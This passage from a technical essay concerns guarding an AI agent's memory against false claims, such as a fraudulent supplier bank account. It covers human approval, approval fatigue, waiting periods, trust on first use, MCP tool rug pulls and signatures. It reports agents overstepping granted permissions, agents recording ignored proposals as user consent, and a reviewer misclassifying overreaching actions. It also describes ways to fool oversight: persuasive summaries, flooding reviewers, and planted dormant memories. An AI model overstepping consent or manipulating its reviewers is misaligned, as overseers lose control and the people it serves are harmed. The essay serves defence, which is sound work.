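An agent can apply the same reasoning to ordinary claims by recording the earliest known source of each quarantined report and counting those sources instead of the reports. Confirmers controlled by the same administrator should also count as one. When the agent cannot trace a report, the safe assumption is that the report shares a source with the others. This keeps out many false claims but also leaves many true ones in quarantine, including nearly everything that only one source can know. For example, only a supplier can announce its bank details, so a second source can only confirm that the supplier announced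 them.

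## Human approval

When the agent can't find a second source, it can ask a person. The accountant, for example, can phone the supplier, and the company can hold her responsible for her answer. But her approval is evidence for the claim only if she checked something, and recent experiments suggest that people often approve requests without checking much.

### Three questions behind one button

Suppose the agent shows an accountant a box that reads "Supplier has a new bank account. OK?" If she clicks "OK", she may mean that the account belongs to the supplier, that the agent may save the account number, or that the agent may use it to pay today's invoice.

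A person's approval justifies promoting a claim only if she is confirming that the claim is true and has evidence for it. If she agrees only to store the claim, it should stay in quarantine, because people keep notes for many reasons besides believing them. If she approves a payment, her approval covers only that payment.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) gives the example of a stored shipping address, which an agent can use to ship routine printed documents without asking but should confirm again before shipping something valuable. A single general approval of the address would not cover both uses.

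A refusal is as ambiguous as an approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 about permission requests from AI agents. It recommends that systems distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. If the accountant refuses a payment because the goods haven't arrived, the agent should not conclude that the account number is false.

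### Knowing when to ask

A developer can trigger approval requests with a fixed rule, such as asking about every change of bank details, or with a program that scores each claim's risk. The developer can also let the model decide when to ask. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (Li, Yao and Zheng, 2026) tests how well models make that decision.

Each question in the benchmark gives a model a possible memory and a later situation where it might be useful. The model can save the memory for good, use it only for the current task, check it against an outside source, or ask the user. "I always prefer dark mode" is worth saving, while "Use APA for this report" applies only to that report. If the model remembers that a restaurant was open one night, it needs to check again before relying on that a month later. If the user says "Make it like last time" and several earlier documents fit, only the user can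 say which one.

The correct choice was to check in 18 of the 70 test questions and to ask the user in 12. The table shows the percentage of those cases in which each model chose correctly, first with only the definitions of the four options and then with five rules for choosing.

| Model | Asked the user: definitions | Asked the user: rules | Checked a source: definitions | Checked a source: rules |
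|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50 | 75 | 94 | 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 67 | 89 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0 | 8 | 67 | 94 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 42 | 25 | 72 | 89 |

Every model was better at recognising when to check a source than when to ask the user. But the samples were tiny, and after correction for multiple comparisons the difference was significant in only three of twelve tests, none of them with a Claude model. The rules also left out some situations that call for asking the user, such as conflicting instructions. The models tested were older or small, and newer ones may do better.

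When the models had to call a tool instead of naming an option, Sonnet's overall accuracy fell from 81% to 53% and Gemma's from 63% to 16%. Gemma wrote to memory on 41 of the 70 questions without once asking the user. The instructions differed too, so the tool format may not be the cause. Still, a developer who wants the agent to ask about every new bank account should enforce that in program code rather than rely on the model to ask.

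The distinction between checking a source and asking the user also applies to a supplier's bank details. The accountant is the authority on what the company wants to pay, but not on where the supplier banks, so the agent should ask her to phone the supplier, not only to confirm the account number herself.

### What the person sees

If the agent writes the approval request, the request will repeat any mistakes the agent has made. For example, "Supplier has updated its bank details" implies that the supplier made contact and omits that the only source is a web page. An attacker can exploit this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that use a harmless-looking summary to win a reviewer's approval.

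Anthropic faced a similar problem with the automated reviewer for its coding agent, Claude Code. In the agent's "auto mode", a second model approves or blocks its riskier actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because the agent could talk it into a bad decision. When Anthropic also showed it the explanations and the output of tools, the reviewer got worse at judging actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

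To judge a claim, the accountant needs to see more than a command. The request can show her the original passage instead of the agent's account of it, and ordinary program code can fill in the rest. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* recommends sending doubtful memory entries to a quarantine queue for human review, with the agent, session, time and source attached. For a change of bank account, the request should also show the old account number and the phone number the company had on file before the notice appeared.

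More detail helps the approver only if she can use it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which explanations sometimes made people rely on an AI too much, but reduced this overreliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. People also relied on AI less when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation.

An approval request could use both findings by hiding the digits of the new account number. The accountant would phone the supplier and type in the number she hears, and a program would compare it with the one in quarantine. She can't do this out of habit, the way she could click "OK". Her other options could be labelled "keep this unverified", "pay this invoice only" and "reject", so that the record shows what she agreed to.

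### How carefully people look

In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts; the company's earlier figure was 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only 1% were bad. To measure attention, someone has to plant bad requests and count how many are approved.

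Anthropic tested human approval with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Real users may well be more careful, because the testers had no projects of their own at stake. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was making the case for its own product.

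Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is good evidence of *approval fatigue*, in which people stop reading requests because they have seen so many. But fatigue can't be the main problem here, because five in six testers approved the command even early in a session.

People did better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 60% of these unrequested actions and allowed 94% of the actions the task required.

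Another 35 participants first set rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the actions that overreached, compared with 40% in the group that approved everything one by one, even though they saw fewer prompts (10.9 on average instead of 18). The two rates aren't directly comparable, because people in the rule-setting group saw a prompt only when their own rules called for it. Setting rules may have made people feel protected. Sending people fewer requests doesn't guarantee that they will read each one more carefully.

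Reviewers who do check may not know enough to see what is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks, and participants were warned that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The six beginners fixed 17% of the defects they faced and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups are small. People who often used agents did no better than people who seldom did.

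A reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that a claim is true. In one experiment, time spent was more informative than confidence, since participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The agent should record what the reviewer did to check the claim, not how confident the reviewer felt.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 18.2% of the general public followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks, compared with 8.3% of cadets at West Point, the US military academy. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathology experts gave up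 a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, and corrected a mistake after seeing its advice in 29. Time pressure didn't make experts give up correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

These rates are fairly low, and the people in both experiments had material they could judge for themselves. The accountant can't tell from a web page who owns an account, so she has less information to check the agent's suggestion against.

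### The arithmetic of attention

Suppose an agent sends all 1,000 of its candidate claims to a reviewer, and 1% of them are bad. If she catches 60% of the bad claims, about the rate in Yan's one-by-one group, she stops six and approves four for the trusted store. Those four are 40% of the bad claims but only 0.4% of the promoted claims, so the same result can look alarming or excellent depending on the denominator. That group also refused 6% of required actions. If the reviewer refuses good claims at the same rate, she turns away about 59 of them.

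A rule's *review burden* is the share of candidate claims it sends to a person. The agent could reduce it from 100% to 10% by sending only the riskiest 100 of 1,000 claims and promoting the other 900 automatically. The result depends on how many of the ten bad claims are among the 100 and how carefully the reviewer checks this smaller set.

| Claims reviewed | Bad claims among them | Share caught | Bad claims endorsed | Bad claims never reviewed | Total promoted |
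|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 10 | 60% | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Riskiest 100, same care | 8 | 60% | 3.2 | 2 | 5.2 |
| Riskiest 100, more care | 8 | 90% | 0.8 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Riskiest 100, more care, poor sorting | 5 | 90% | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 |

If sorting sends a share s of the bad claims to the reviewer and she catches a share c of those, the share of bad claims promoted is 1 − sc. If she would catch 60% of bad claims when reviewing everything, reviewing only the riskiest tenth lets fewer bad claims through only if sc is above 0.6. With s at 0.8, she has to catch more than 75% of the bad claims she sees.

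She would have more time for each request, since a hundred requests at five minutes each take as long as a thousand at 30 seconds, a little over eight hours. But assuming that her catch rate would rise from 60% to 90% is hopeful, given Yan's results and how little Anthropic's testers caught when fresh. Five minutes is long enough for a phone call, which could raise the rate that far, but rereading the agent's summary probably wouldn't.

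Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires with each request. In one version, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request until reliability reaches 20%. When the system sent this reviewer all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. That fell to 42% when it sent only 64% of the actions. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue rather than measuring it in people.

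If the same reviewer checked all 1,000 claims without a rest, and the bad ones were scattered evenly, she would catch about 24% of them and 7.6 would get through. If she checked only the riskiest 100, she would catch about 56% of the eight bad claims among them, and 5.6 would get through in total. Putting the riskiest claims first would help further, because she would see them while fresh.

An attacker can also tire the reviewer by surrounding one bad request with many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, 50 harmless actions gave the bad one a 40% chance of approval when the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer. When the system sent 26% of them, the attack did not succeed until there were about 100 harmless actions. An agent could also limit how many requests any one outside source can cause.

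### How far a "yes" reaches

An agent can misuse even a careful approval by applying it too widely. Liang and colleagues found that permissions from coding tasks carried over to simulated everyday tasks, where the agents took unsafe actions about as often as in coding. When a user said "you should prioritize speed here", only 32 of the 575 resulting notes tied the remark to that task. Giving the agent the full transcript instead of its own note did not always help. In jobs where the agent applied a batch of already reviewed decisions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the unsafe change about 83% of the time with either one.

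Anthropic reports a related weakness in its automated reviewer, which missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

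Agents can also record a user's approval when the user gave none. Chen and colleagues looked at what Hermes and another personal agent, OpenJarvis, stored when a user ignored the assistant's proposal. Of the ignored proposals that the agents kept, 86% to 100% appeared in memory as confirmed information or facts about the user. In a collection of real conversations, users did not respond to 24.3% of the assistant's proposals.

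One remedy is a ledger that records each arrangement, who proposed it, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and which words in the conversation show this. Fixed rules check any consequential action against the ledger before the agent takes it. With LangMem as the memory, the ledger and rules cut unauthorized actions from 30% to 9% with one model and from 44% to 8% with another. The agents still handled only 36% and 51% of the paired conversations correctly, so they often failed to act on arrangements that the user had accepted.

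Untrusted content can also be designed to obtain a user's consent. In Dash and colleagues' tests, some planted commands took effect when the user gave a genuine "yes" to a different question. To prevent this, program code should create each approval request, attach the exact claim to it and accept only an answer to that request. A system can also tie an authorization cryptographically to a single action.

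### When requests outnumber reviewers

If 50 requests arrive each day and the reviewer can handle 40, 200 are waiting after 20 working days, which is five days' work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls such overload "oversight saturation" and warns that approval can become a reflex long before any visible failure. People may also switch the requests off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts disabled. People could easily do the same with GovMem, which sent 69% of candidate claims to a person in one test.

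Unanswered requests can expire to keep the queue from growing, as long as the agent keeps the expired claims in quarantine and never treats silence as approval. But expiry hides the shortage of reviewers. In the example, ten claims a day would expire unreviewed, including some true ones that the company needed. Someone should count the expired requests, and a request tied to an invoice should go to another person before the invoice is due.

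A second reviewer helps less than it seems, because some bad claims look genuine to both reviewers. If the first reviewer endorsed four bad claims and the second catches 60% of them, 1.6 remain. But if three of the four look entirely genuine in the request, the second reviewer can catch only the fourth, with the same 60% chance, and an average of 3.4 remain. It would be better to give the reviewers different evidence, by having one read the passage and the other phone the supplier.

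Sampling is useful mainly for measurement. If the 900 automatically promoted claims include two bad ones, a random check of 100 will miss both about 79% of the time. Over many months, though, random checks would show whether the sorting works. The company can also plant known bad requests, as Anthropic did, to find out how many its reviewers catch. Planted requests may not keep reviewers alert for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

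*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who hand work to agents lose practice in the skills they need to judge it, and recommends training and rotating reviewers. It also points out that an agent's user often has to pursue a goal and oversee the agent at the same time. The accountant is in that position if her job is to get invoices paid on time, so a colleague with no stake in the deadline should decide whether to approve the new account.

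## Waiting periods and trust on first use

If nobody is free to phone the supplier, the agent can use a *waiting period*, holding the claim in quarantine for a set number of days and promoting it if nobody objects. Under *trust on first use*, the agent instead accepts the first value it sees, remembers it, and raises an alarm if the value later changes. The invoice agent could apply a waiting period to the new account number and use trust on first use to protect the old one.

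### When silence is evidence

Surviving a waiting period makes a claim more credible only if somebody might have found it false in that time. Suppose checkers find a false claim at a constant rate of h per day. The chance that it survives t days without an objection is then:

exp(−ht)

With h = 0.1, a false claim lasts ten days on average, and its chance of surviving is 0.50 after one week and 0.12 after three. If h is zero, the chance stays at 1 however long the agent waits.

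If nobody ever objects to a true claim, t days of silence favor the claim by a likelihood ratio of exp(ht). The table applies this to the supplier's new number, which starts at a probability of 0.3 and must reach 0.95 before the agent may pay.

| Rate h, per day | Probability after 7 days | Probability after 21 days | Days needed to reach 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | never |
| 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 379 |
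| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | over 0.999 | 8 |

The invoice is due in 21 days, so h would have to be at least 0.18, which means checkers would have to find a false number within about five and a half days on average. But nobody outside the company can see a number in one agent's quarantine, so h is probably close to zero and a three-week wait proves nothing. The company could raise h by writing to the supplier's address on file that it will switch to the new account on a certain date unless the supplier objects. Even then, silence may only mean that nobody read the message.

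The formula also assumes that someone would eventually find every false claim. If a share u of them would stay undetected forever, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/u. With u at 10%, the probability that the supplier's number is correct levels off at 0.81 however long the agent waits. It can reach 0.95 only if u is below about 2.3%.

### How long malicious software stays online

The best data on waiting come from software packages, which are code that programmers publish in a public registry for others to build into their programs. Many projects use a bot, such as GitHub's Dependabot, that automatically proposes new versions of these packages. If the bot does so immediately, an attacker who steals a maintainer's password can spread a malicious version within minutes. A *cooldown* is a deliberate delay before a project adopts a new version. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes a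 September 2025 attack on about a dozen packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. The malicious versions were online for roughly two hours.

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks that used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious versions stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them and a seven-day wait 40. The removal time of the remaining one is unknown. AWS found that a one-day wait would have avoided every recent incident it examined. William Woodruff, who argued for such waiting periods, or cooldowns, in November 2025, found that eight of the ten attacks he examined had a window of less than a week, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026).

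Santos-Grueiro's figures don't fit a constant rate of discovery. If the rate were constant, a median of 3.1 hours would put h at about 5.4 per day, and only about one malicious version in 200 would last longer than a day, but at least four of the 41 did. Some attacks are presumably much easier to notice than others, so the longer an attack survives, the more likely it is to be one of the hard ones. The sample also contains only attacks that somebody found, so it can't show how large u is.

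Developers disagree about how long to wait. The code editor VS Code delays automatic updates of its extensions by two hours, while the security company Snyk waits 21 days before proposing an upgrade. Dependabot has waited three days by default since July, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026).

Many projects seem to copy the length of their delay from a tool. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects and found 135 that had adopted a delay by the end of April. Among the settings with a general delay, 64.3% used seven days. Of the 75 adoptions motivated only by security, 43 followed a warning from an automated checker. One such checker, zizmor, flags any delay shorter than seven days by default.

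Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, has long used a waiting period for software updates. A new version of a package first enters a release called "unstable". It moves automatically to "testing" after 2 to 10 days, depending on its urgency and whether the package has automated tests. Updates reach the stable release by a separate process. The wait is informative because people running unstable use the package in the meantime. An agent could also vary the wait, making it shorter for claims that have already passed some other check.

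An agent should start the waiting period when checkers can first see the claim. It should ignore the date printed on a web page, because whoever wrote the page chose that date. For one kind of package, Dependabot counts from the date on the code instead of its publication date, so code written 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day wait.

### If everyone waits

The essay *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait to install a new version benefit from the harm done to people who don't. Attackers break into the computers of those who install it immediately, somebody notices, and the registry removes the package before the others adopt it. If everybody waited a week, the essay argues, the attack would be discovered a week later.

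The usual reply is that maintainers, security researchers and automated scanners examine new packages whether or not anyone installs them. AWS points out that scanners can't start until a package is public, so a delay gives them time they would not otherwise have. In the formula, h is the sum of a rate for scanners and a rate for users, and universal waiting removes only the users' rate. The essay concedes that scanners are improving and that giving them more time is an easy gain.

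This reply is convincing for software but much less so for facts. A scanner can recognise malicious code by what it does, but Karunanidhi's filter accepted every false memory because nothing in the text showed that it was false. For a bank account number, nearly all of h comes from people who know the right number or try to use the wrong one. If all of a company's agents quarantine the number and wait for another agent to report a problem, none of them will ever report one.

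The essay proposes an *upload queue* instead of separate cooldowns. The registry holds every release for a few days before anyone can install it. Scanners and volunteers examine the release, and every maintainer is notified, so if someone publishes with a maintainer's stolen password, that maintainer finds out. A queue also protects people who forget to set a delay, or who install a package by hand outside the project where they set one. An agent's memory needs the same protection, because a waiting period doesn't help if another program can write directly to the trusted store.

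The essay's author also runs Soapstones, a public memory where AI agents record how to do things, and thinks it needs two queues, one for moderators to check each entry for attacks and one for the agent's owner to check it for secrets. Most of the evidence about an entry would come from these reviewers, so the system would have the same review burden as human approval.

### True claims that can't wait

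A waiting period also delays true claims, which can be urgent. Dependabot therefore exempts security updates from its three-day wait. An attacker would like to use the exemption too, so the reason for skipping the wait shouldn't depend on the new claim alone. Hex, a package manager for the programming language Elixir, handles this well by lifting the wait if the version already in use has a published security advisory, which is information about the old version.

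A notice from the supplier might add that the old account closes on Friday. A thief would write the same thing, so the agent should not shorten the wait because of it. If the bank returns a payment sent to the old account, that is separate evidence that the account has closed, but it doesn't show that the new number is right. The company should therefore hold the payment and phone the supplier.

Waiting costs the company almost nothing until the invoice is due, after which late fees and annoyance add up each day. In this example, a false number costs 19 times as much as an ordinary delay, so the due date alone doesn't justify promoting the claim.

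### Attackers who can wait longer

GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against a backdoor that lies dormant in a release. The best-known patient attack targeted XZ Utils, compression tools that many Linux systems include. Tanaka and colleagues note that the attacker planted a backdoor in 2024 after a long campaign to win the maintainer's trust. A waiting period for each release would not have affected that campaign, which ended before the malicious release appeared. Limits based on account age, such as Wikipedia's limits for new editors, have a similar weakness because an attacker can open an account early.

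Delay may still have limited the damage. Commenters in the forum discussion *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* argue that the release schedules of systems such as Ubuntu act as a cooldown period, which allowed people to catch the XZ backdoor before it got much worse. A forum is weak evidence, but the argument is plausible. However, waiting helps only if somebody finds the problem during the delay, and a false account number is hard to detect until somebody uses it.

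Planted memories can stay dormant in the same way. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studied documents that cause an assistant to save a made-up fact about its user. It placed each of 400 such memories among harmless ones, then started new conversations without the original document, half on a related topic and half on an unrelated one. When a separate model selected which memories to use, it picked the planted one in 90% to 98% of related conversations, depending on the assistant and the kind of memory, but in only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. In related conversations, the six assistants acted on the retrieved memory 42% to 89% of the time. Newer models may resist planted memories better, but the difference between related and unrelated topics comes mostly from how memory search works.

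This is a problem for an agent that stores a claim on probation and trusts it after a month without trouble. If the agent handled no business with the supplier that month, the false number had almost no chance to cause trouble, so h was close to zero. The test in *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) puts two harmless sessions between the one that plants an instruction and the one that triggers it. A rule that promoted claims after two quiet sessions would promote that instruction right before the session that triggers it.

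Counting relevant uses is better than counting days. For a user's preferred meeting time, three meetings without a complaint are good evidence that the time is right. For a bank account, the first relevant use is the payment, so no earlier use can show whether the account details are correct.

### How SSH remembers a server

Trust on first use avoids the delay by accepting a value immediately. Its best-known example is SSH (Secure Shell), which people use to log in to remote computers over an encrypted connection. Each server has a public key, which it sends to anyone who connects, and a matching private key, which it uses to prove that the public key is its own. But a user who connects for the first time can't tell whether a key belongs to the right server or to somebody who is intercepting the connection. SSH handles this in four steps:

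1. The user's program contacts a server by name and receives a public key.
2. It looks up the name in a file of servers that it already knows.
3. If the name isn't there, the program shows the user the key's *fingerprint*, a short code computed from the key, and asks whether to accept it. If the user agrees, the program saves the name and the key together.
4. On later visits, the program compares the server's key with the saved one. If they match, it connects without asking about the key. If they differ, it warns of a possible attack and may refuse to connect.

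Pham and Aura, in *Security Analysis of Leap-of-Faith Protocols*, explain that trust on first use is secure only if no attacker is present at the first connection. They think this assumption is fairly reasonable for SSH. The user starts every connection, so an attacker has to be on the route at the right moment. An eavesdropper also can't tell a first connection from a later one, so to catch the first ones he would have to attack all of them and set off alarms for most users. Even if he succeeds once, the real server's key will set off an alarm as soon as he stops intercepting.

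An agent that reads web pages and email lacks most of these protections. Pham and Aura found that trust on first use is much weaker in systems where either side can start the conversation, because an attacker can make contact first under any name the victim doesn't yet know. Anyone can email an agent, so a thief can pose as a new supplier before the real one writes. The agent will then save the thief's account number and flag the genuine one as suspicious. The agent should take its first value only from an exchange that the company started, such as the signed contract.

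The agent also has to keep the saved value. Pham and Aura warn that when a program loses its saved keys, every connection becomes a first connection again. Similarly, if consolidation dropped the supplier's old account number from the invoice agent's memory, the agent would treat the next number to arrive as the first. Pham and Aura also describe attackers who flood a program with new names until it has to discard some of its records. An agent with a fixed memory size could lose its saved account numbers in the same way, unless it stores them separately.

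### Whether anyone checks the fingerprint

A careful user could make the first connection safe by phoning the server's administrator and comparing fingerprints. *Do Users Verify SSH Keys?* (2011), by the computer scientist Gutmann, has a one-word abstract: "No." Gutmann had planned to test whether users would notice a fingerprint that was almost right. To find out how often they checked at all, he asked the support staff of two large organisations how many people had called or emailed to verify a server's key when it changed. The organisations had several thousand computer-literate users, but the staff could neither remember nor find a record of a single case over several years. Gutmann dropped the experiment because, with no recorded checks, almost-right fingerprints could not lower the rate.

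This evidence is limited because it rests on the memory and records of support staff, and some users may have checked in another way. But Tatu Ylonen, who invented SSH, came to the same view eight years later. He wrote in *SSH Key Management Challenges and Requirements* (2019) that users generally accept unknown keys without verifying them. He thinks trust on first use works well for small, stable groups of computers with knowledgeable users but offers little security in large organisations where computers change all the time.

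Ylonen's main reason is the number of legitimate changes. An organisation with 100,000 servers may easily reinstall 2,000 of them a day, usually with new keys. If each reinstallation sets off one alarm and there is one real attack a day, only one alarm in 2,001 is real. Refusing every changed key would stop the attack, but would also cut people off from servers they need for work.

### A stable value can still be false

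Trust on first use detects only changes, so it cannot catch a value that was false from the start. If a supplier's page shows the same account number every week for a year, the later visits add almost no evidence that the number is genuine, because a thief's page would do the same. The repeated matches may still make people more confident. If the stored number is false and the supplier later sends the true one, the agent treats the correction as suspicious.

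A completed payment is better evidence. If the company pays an invoice and the supplier confirms from a known phone number that the money arrived, the agent has good reason to trust the account. It should record that confirmation, not just how many times it has seen the account number.

A value can also stay the same after an attacker takes over whatever it identifies. Santos-Grueiro tested a rule that remembers which accounts have published a package and raises an alarm when a new one does. The rule missed all 21 malicious versions it could be tested on, because the attackers used accounts that had published the package before. Ylonen describes a different case, in which an organisation's 30,000 computers shared one SSH key. A user could connect to the wrong computer without any alarm, because the key would match.

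One remedy is to check a computer's key from other places on the network. Perspectives, a 2008 proposal, does this with servers called notaries, which also keep a history of the keys the computer has used. An attacker close to the user may be able to change the key the user receives but not the keys that distant notaries receive. Pham and Aura cite a general condition for such schemes: t attackers can't succeed if there are more than 2t + 1 separate paths. Protecting against one attacker would therefore require at least four paths. Ylonen had not come across anyone using Perspectives.

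Comparing several notaries' views of the supplier's page would reveal an account number changed by tampering with the company's own network. It would not help if the thief controlled the supplier's website, because every notary would see the same false number. The notaries' history of the page would be more useful in that case. If it showed a different number until last Tuesday, the agent would have reason to hold back the new one, even if it had never visited the page before.

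### Tools that change after approval

Agents face a version of the SSH problem with their tools. Many connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a server sends the agent a description of each tool it offers. The user approves the tool, and the agent relies on the description from then on. In a *rug pull*, the provider changes the tool for the worse after the user has approved it. *ETDI* (2025) explains that agent software typically doesn't fetch and check the full description again before each use. If the tool's name and version stay the same, the user isn't asked to approve it again. In March 2026, *MCP-38* found that this was still the case.

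The obvious defence is *pinning*. When the user approves a tool, the agent stores a hash of the tool's description, a short code that changes if any character in the text changes. Before each later use, the agent hashes the description again and asks for approval again if the two hashes differ.

Harmless changes are common enough to make trust on first use annoying. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, compared the published versions of 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry. In 40.6% of them, the description or the destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same. The servers that changed typically did so on the day they first appeared, so a review at installation was often out of date within hours. Of the 8,900 servers, 370 (4.2%) moved to a different internet host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor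 the agent can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Kraishan recommends trust on first use for hosts and package contents, with a warning to the user when either changes.

The number of alarms depends on what the agent pins. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and found that 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, but the description changed in only 3.3%. A company with 50 typical servers would get about six alarms a month if it pinned the whole entry and fewer than two if it pinned only the description. Because 5% of servers accounted for 61% of the changes, a company could avoid many alarms by not using the few servers that change most often. The description in the registry is a short summary. These figures don't cover the detailed tool descriptions that a server sends to the agent, which the registry doesn't hold,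 so the agent has to pin those itself.

A tool's behaviour can also change while its description stays the same. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, repeatedly sent the same test requests to 59 real tools over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their answers even though the researchers had fixed the version numbers. ProbeID therefore records a trusted tool's answers to a bank of test requests, later repeats a secret selection of them, and rejects the tool if its new answers differ too much.

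In a trial with an agent, ProbeID reduced the number of tasks affected by altered tools from 15 to 9 out of 16. In a related test, two of the ten altered tools always passed because none of the test requests touched the part that had changed. ProbeID also can't detect a tool that gives the right answers while secretly sending data elsewhere. Like SSH, it checks against what it recorded first, so a tool that was already malicious at approval will pass.

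### Alarms that are usually false

If most changes are legitimate, people learn to dismiss the warnings, much as they learn to approve requests without reading them. The blog post *Short Take* (2020) quotes a real email to students who had received SSH's warning about a changed key. The email told them to delete the saved key and log in again, but did not suggest checking the new key.

Santos-Grueiro measured a similar effect among programmers. The package installer pnpm has an optional rule that refuses a package version if the evidence of its origin is weaker than for an earlier version. This is a form of trust on first use, since earlier versions set the standard for later ones. The rule blocked 16 of the 1,000 most downloaded packages. Fourteen were blocked because of a single version of the semver package, which a maintainer had published by hand to fix a security flaw.

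Of 4,516 public projects that had turned the rule on, 37.1% exempted something from it, and 290 exempted whole packages. Exempting a whole package instead of one version can let in a malicious release. In March, an attacker took over axios, a popular package. Its maintainers had published version 0.30.3 by hand, and the attacker published 0.30.4. A project that exempted all of axios to get the first would have accepted the second too. An agent that lets a user dismiss an alarm should therefore apply the exception only to that one value, so that accepting one new account number doesn't turn off the alarm for any later change to the supplier's account.

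Developers can avoid some false alarms by not pinning details that change routinely. When Santos-Grueiro pinned the full identity of whoever signed each version, 75.8% of packages set off at least one alarm, largely because the identity included the name of the code branch or version tag. Leaving out that name reduced the share to 13.9%. For a supplier, the agent should pin the account number and the account holder's name, and ignore the wording and layout of the page.

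The pnpm rule and a waiting period also catch different attacks. The rule flagged only 17 of the 41 malicious versions, but these included all five that a one-day wait would have missed. Together the two would have stopped every attack in the sample. That result would probably not last, because the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the rule by adding the missing evidence.

Bank details suit trust on first use better than SSH keys or tools do, because they change rarely. If a company has 200 suppliers and each changes its bank once in ten years, it will see 20 genuine changes a year. If thieves also send five false notices a year, the company will get 25 alarms. An accountant who dismissed them all would be right 80% of the time, which is below the 95% that a payment needs. But 25 alarms a year are few enough for someone to check each one by phone.

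*Short Take* also criticizes SSH's alarm for going to the wrong person. A student who sees the warning cannot tell whether the university replaced its server. On the web, public logs of new certificates let a site's operator see when somebody obtains one in the site's name, and the operator knows whether it is legitimate. Similarly, an alarm about a changed account number should reach the supplier, through the phone number already on file, because only the supplier knows whether it has changed banks.

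## Cryptographic attestation and labels of origin

The company can phone the number on file to find out whether the supplier sent the notice. A digital signature provides some of the same evidence without a call, and an agent can check one almost instantly. But most of what an agent reads is unsigned, so the agent also needs its own record of where each claim came from.

### What a valid signature proves

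Signatures build on hashes, the short codes an agent can use to pin a tool's description. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text with the same hash. To sign a notice, the supplier computes its hash and combines it with a private key that only the supplier should have. Anyone with the matching public key can check the result. A *certificate* is a statement that a public key belongs to a named party, signed by an organisation the reader already trusts. Without one, the agent may have to accept the first key it sees, as SSH users usually do. An *attestation* is a signed statement about who produced some data, how, or in what state.

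| Question about a signed notice of a new account | Answer if the signature is valid |
|---|---|
| Did someone with the private key sign this text? | Yes |
| Has the text changed since then? | No |
| Does the key belong to the supplier? | Only if a certificate or an earlier exchange shows it |
| Did the supplier mean to sign it? | Unknown, since a thief may have used the key |
| Is the account number right? | Unknown, since the bookkeeper may have mistyped it |
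| Is it still current? | Unknown, since an old notice keeps its valid signature |
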